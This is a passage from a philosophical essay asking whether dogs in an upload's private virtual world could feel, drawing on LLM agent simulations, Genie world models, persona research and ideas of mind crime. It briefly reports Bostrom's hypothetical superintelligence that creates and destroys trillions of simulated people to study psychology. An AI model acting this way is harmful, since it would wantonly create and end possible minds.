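Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory, so it falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the program stores the memory. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. For relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. It rescales all three measures to between 0 and 1, adds them up, and puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt.

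The characters in the town were people, but the method would work for a dog. Suppose the upload stepped on the dog's paw last week and is now walking towards it again. To use invented numbers, the dog's memory of being stepped on might score 0.4 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, or 2.2 in total. Its memory of drinking water a minute ago might score 1, 0 and 0.1, or 1.1 in total. The memory of being stepped on goes into the prompt, and the model writes that the dog backs away.

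The program also draws conclusions from the memories. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to 150, which happened two or three times a day, it gives the model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for three questions that those memories could answer. The program then retrieves the memories relevant to each question, prompts the model for conclusions, and stores them as new memories. For the dog, one such memory might be "The walker is clumsy but means well".

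Finally, the model plans each day in five to eight parts and divides these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a student called Klaus would have had lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch is plausible at each of those times.

The team gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations, and five of them turned up at the right time. But they sometimes failed to retrieve a memory or added made-up details. Park and colleagues compare them to animated Disney characters and say that their behaviour doesn't imply genuine agency.

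*Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, put up to about a thousand characters into Minecraft. It describes how a character with no food, when asked what it is eating, may answer "a bagel." The answer then goes into later prompts, and the character stops looking for food. A dog controlled by a language model could likewise stop being hungry because of a false sentence in its prompt.

Each Minecraft character has ten modules, for jobs such as speech, movement and setting goals. They run at the same time and share one stored record of the character's state. At first, this meant a character could promise someone a pickaxe and then wander off to explore. Altera added a controller that receives a small part of the record, makes one decision and broadcasts it to the other modules. *Project Sid* notes that some scientists consider this arrangement a core part of human consciousness. But Tomasik's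 simple robot has the same arrangement, and few people would call it conscious.

Project Sid's societies lasted four hours, but Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, kept theirs running for 15 days. Each character had an automatic log of events, a diary it wrote itself and a record of its relationships. The team ran five worlds with the same rules and roles but different language models, and the outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. An upload's dog might therefore change a good deal if the AI replaced the language model that controlled it.

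*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) followed 50 characters for about 700 simulated hours, during which their social network shrank to lasting pairs. Each character took a turn when it received a message or after half an hour without activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveys simulations with up to a million characters.

### Worlds drawn one frame at a time

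A trained model can now also generate the world in which language-model characters act. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind system that turns a written description into an explorable landscape with plants and animals. The system generates 24 images a second, each based on the description, the user's actions and the earlier images. It has no explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, whereas an ordinary game engine stores the shape and position of every tree.

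Its visual memory goes back about a minute, or 1,440 images. If a dog ran behind an oak and stayed there for three minutes, a different dog might come out. A scripted world has a record we could check for where the dog is and how hungry it is, but a program that only predicts the next image doesn't need such a record and may not have one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list interactions between several independent characters as an unsolved problem.

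Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to testers in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes and adds sound. Its characters can hold conversations and react to events as they happen. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its language model, Gemini, steers the scene between the user's instructions. Objects still change or vanish, especially in longer sessions.

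DeepMind thinks progress will come from combining language models and code with image generation. In a private world, a program like Park's could store the dog's name, age and memories, while a program like Genie drew its fur and made it run. The dog would then still be the same dog when it came out from behind the oak. If somebody trod on its paw, the first program would determine that it yelped and the second would produce the sound, but neither would represent a dog's nerves.

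### If one model plays a thousand dogs

Even if a model-driven dog could be hurt, it would be unclear who had been hurt. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that one name on a screen can stand for a model's parameters, a database of memories, safety filters and several separate runs of the model.

Suppose one language model plays a thousand dogs. An instance, meaning one continuous run of the model on one growing text, may be a better candidate for a moral patient than the model itself, because the model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. There are then a thousand candidates if every dog has its own instance, but only one if a single instance writes the behaviour of all the dogs.

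We could also count personas, the characters that a model adopts. Researchers can get a model to show a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then its opposite, and compare the activity inside the network. The difference helps them predict when the model is about to show the trait. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains two views that the researchers Beckmann and Butlin have built on this work. On the instance-persona view, a candidate mind is a stretch of one instance in which the model keeps the same persona. On the model-persona view, all stretches with the same persona belong to one candidate, even across instances. A thousand spaniels with the same cheerful persona, each run by a separate instance, would be a thousand candidates on the first view but only one on the second. Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have settled which view is right.

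Each way of counting minds has a drawback. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) quotes David Chalmers's remark that personas within an instance would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified". Persistence matters for a dog because someone who hurts it can make amends only if the dog lasts long enough.

The philosopher Simon, whom *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* cites, thinks that if such a network were conscious, its experience would belong to the underlying computation and not necessarily to the character. A model writing about an injured dog might then feel no more pain than a novelist would, and a model playing a happy dog might be miserable, so we couldn't infer the model's feelings from the dog's behaviour. Keeling and Street, by contrast, defend the idea that characters themselves have minds. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds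 in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character can have a mind and a continuous psychology even if several models produce its behaviour, but treats consciousness as a separate question.

Even the wording of the prompt may affect how a model produces an animal's behavior. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares characters that a model role-plays with characters in stories it writes. Role-played characters keep a core of the internal features of the model's usual assistant persona, but story characters don't. So a model might produce the same bark in different ways when given "You are Rex, a spaniel" and "Write what Rex the spaniel does next." Neither finding shows whether anyone feels anything or, if so, who does.

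These dogs might matter morally even if they existed only briefly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that an instance lasting a few minutes could be sentient, even though it could hardly be a person. Shulman and Bostrom warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that ordinary software habits, such as deleting an old version when a better one comes out, could give digital minds enormous numbers of very short lives. If each instance counts separately, a program that started a new one for every bark would create and end a life each time.

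### What an upload must believe about a copied dog

The emulated dog is a simpler case, at least for someone who is an emulation too. An upload who thinks it is conscious because it is a working copy of a conscious brain should accept this argument:

1. A good enough working copy of a conscious brain is conscious.
2. Living dogs have conscious brains.
3. So an equally good copy of a dog's brain is conscious.

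The upload could reject the second premise, but few scientists would agree. Its claim to know that it is conscious is a poor reason for treating the two copies differently, because a living dog can't make that claim either, and a language model can easily produce the words "I am in pain". The argument does depend on the copies being equally good. If the AI copied the upload neuron by neuron but reduced the dog to a few dozen brain regions, the upload could consistently doubt that the dog felt anything.

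A related argument works even for someone who isn't sure that copies are conscious. If copies aren't conscious, the uploaded owner can't enjoy the private world and so loses nothing by being kind to an emulated dog, but if they are, the dog can suffer. Anyone designing a world for an upload should therefore assume that emulated dogs can feel. This argument doesn't extend to the living humans whom Yampolskiy also has in mind, since they would be conscious whether or not copies are.

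Neither argument gives any reason to think a scripted or model-driven dog feels anything, because nobody copied a dog's brain to make it. A large network might still be conscious for some other reason.

### Mind crime and suffering subroutines

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "mind crime" to mean harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. One of his examples is a superintelligence that runs trillions of detailed simulations of people to study psychology, and destroys them when it has learned enough. Ziesche and Yampolskiy extend the idea to uploads who deliberately hurt the characters in their worlds.

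An AI could commit a mind crime even in a world where every visible animal was a puppet. To make a dog convincing, the AI has to predict what a dog would do, and the most accurate way might be to simulate a dog's brain out of sight. If the uploaded person stepped on the dog's paw, the simulated brain might feel it, even though the visible dog was only a picture.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worried about the same thing happening with people. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, he wished for a test that an AI could apply to a program before running it. The test could wrongly flag a harmless program as a possible person, but it must never clear a program that was one. This is much easier than defining a person, because the test only has to recognise some of the programs that clearly aren't people.

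To protect dogs, the test would have to rule out sentience instead, which fewer programs could pass. A few hundred lines of handwritten script probably would, but a large trained network probably wouldn't, since nobody can say what all its parts do. An AI that applied the test strictly would fill the wood with scripted dogs. The upload would have to put up with a dog that didn't understand rafts, which seems a minor loss if the alternative is a serious risk of hurting something.

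Tomasik doubts that any computation is completely safe. Ziesche and Yampolskiy quote his description of a paradise whose inhabitants never consciously suffer. Their minds still contain "suffering subroutines", such as brain signals that compete to control a person's behavior and lose. The computer's operating system might contain them too. Tomasik thinks we could eliminate this kind of suffering only by giving up computation.

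This depends on his view that very simple processes can be sentient to a tiny degree. Even if he is right, the objection also applies to living people, whose brains contain signals that lose such competitions. It might be a reason to use less computation, which would favour the script over the emulation. But operations per second are a poor measure of suffering, since a weather forecast can use more of them than a dog's brain would.

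### Making the upload feel the harm

Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose requiring anyone who builds worlds for uploads to give each upload an extra sense for perceiving computed signs of suffering in the characters it interacts with. When these signs reach a set threshold, the upload would have to stop whatever is causing the suffering. If it carries on, the program could punish it or stop the action automatically.

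They prefer this to a simple ban on cruelty because an upload might not know what hurts an unfamiliar creature. They also want the sense to use internal measurements rather than behaviour, which is easy to fake. If the upload stepped on an emulated dog's paw, the program could detect activity in the circuits that make pain unpleasant, and the upload would feel a warning and lift its foot. The upload would feel no warning if it stepped on a scripted dog, even though the dog would yelp.

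Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit that the rule has gaps. An upload who enjoyed dog fights could watch two emulated dogs without touching either, or order one character to beat another, and the sense wouldn't register the suffering. It would also miss the suffering of a dog that was bored or that another animal had attacked. They suggest it could pick up suffering the upload hadn't caused and prompt the upload to help, but this would take away some of the freedom the world was meant to provide. They don't know what to do about hostile characters, apart from leaving them out or treating harm to them as self-defence. The rule also doesn't protect suffering subroutines.

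Using puppets for the wolves and deer would close some of these gaps. Others come from relying on the upload's reaction, because someone who feels uncomfortable near an unhappy dog may find it easier to avoid the dog than to help it.

A more basic problem is that we have no tested measure of suffering. A precise record of a computer's steps doesn't show which of them are painful, though Ziesche and Yampolskiy say such records should make digital suffering easier to measure than human suffering. They cite a leg reflex that doctors use as an objective measure of pain. Doctors trust it because they could compare it with what patients said, and even so, people with spinal injuries can show similar reflexes in legs they can't feel.

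Uploads could help with this. If we already accept that they are conscious, researchers could find out which activity in their brains goes with reports of pain, then look for the matching circuits in emulated dogs, since human and dog brains have much in common. This wouldn't work for a language model, which has no such circuits. Researchers could use the method for finding personas to identify a pattern that appears when one of the model's characters is in distress. But the pattern would only predict what the model was about to write, and it would probably appear just as strongly when the model was writing a sad novel. The rule could therefore protect emulated dogs fairly well, but researchers couldn't reliably apply it to model-driven dogs, whose feelings are the hardest to judge.

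### Would a life among puppets be worse?

If the AI used only scripted animals, the moral problem would largely disappear, but the upload might lose something. In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, and you would believe they were real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we care about more than experience. We want to do things and be a certain kind of person, he argued, not just feel as if we do and are.

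Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that life in a virtual world needn't be like this. He considers virtual things real because they are data structures that exist in a computer and have effects. People in a virtual world also make their own choices, whereas he thinks the experiences in Nozick's machine are programmed in advance. An upload who planted an orchard would really have made something, even though the trees were digital.

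This is a good answer to the charge that everything in a private world is an illusion, but it doesn't make a scripted animal a companion. Chalmers distinguishes between being real and being a genuine example of a kind. A simulated calculator is a genuine calculator, but a scripted dog, though a real digital object, is not a genuine dog and isn't fond of anyone.

Whether that makes the upload's life worse depends on what makes a life go well. If only happiness counts, a puppet that makes the upload feel loved is as good as a dog that loves it. If getting what we want also counts, an upload who wants the dog's affection is missing something, even if it never finds out that the dog is a puppet, while one who only wants a warm animal at the foot of the bed is missing nothing.

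We may also be reluctant to enter Nozick's machine partly because we prefer the life we already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their lives outside it, almost half said they would stay. An upload who has lived with a puppet dog for fifty years might likewise prefer to keep that life.

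Yampolskiy suggests that uploads should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. If the characters around an upload were puppets, forgetting would bring its private world much closer to Nozick's machine, because the upload would be wrong about everyone it loved. It would be better to tell the upload which characters are puppets and let it have other company as well. Yampolskiy's proposal lets people visit one another's universes, so an upload could have conscious human friends and still keep scripted robins in the garden.

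An upload who wanted a dog's affection would need a dog that could feel, most likely an emulated one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could give digital minds wishes that are very easy to satisfy, and a dog that wanted little more than food, walks and company would be a modest example. But the dog would still need these things after its owner lost interest, so the world could no longer serve only one person's wishes. Like a good animal shelter, the AI could find out how someone is likely to treat a dog before handing it over, and take it back if things go badly.
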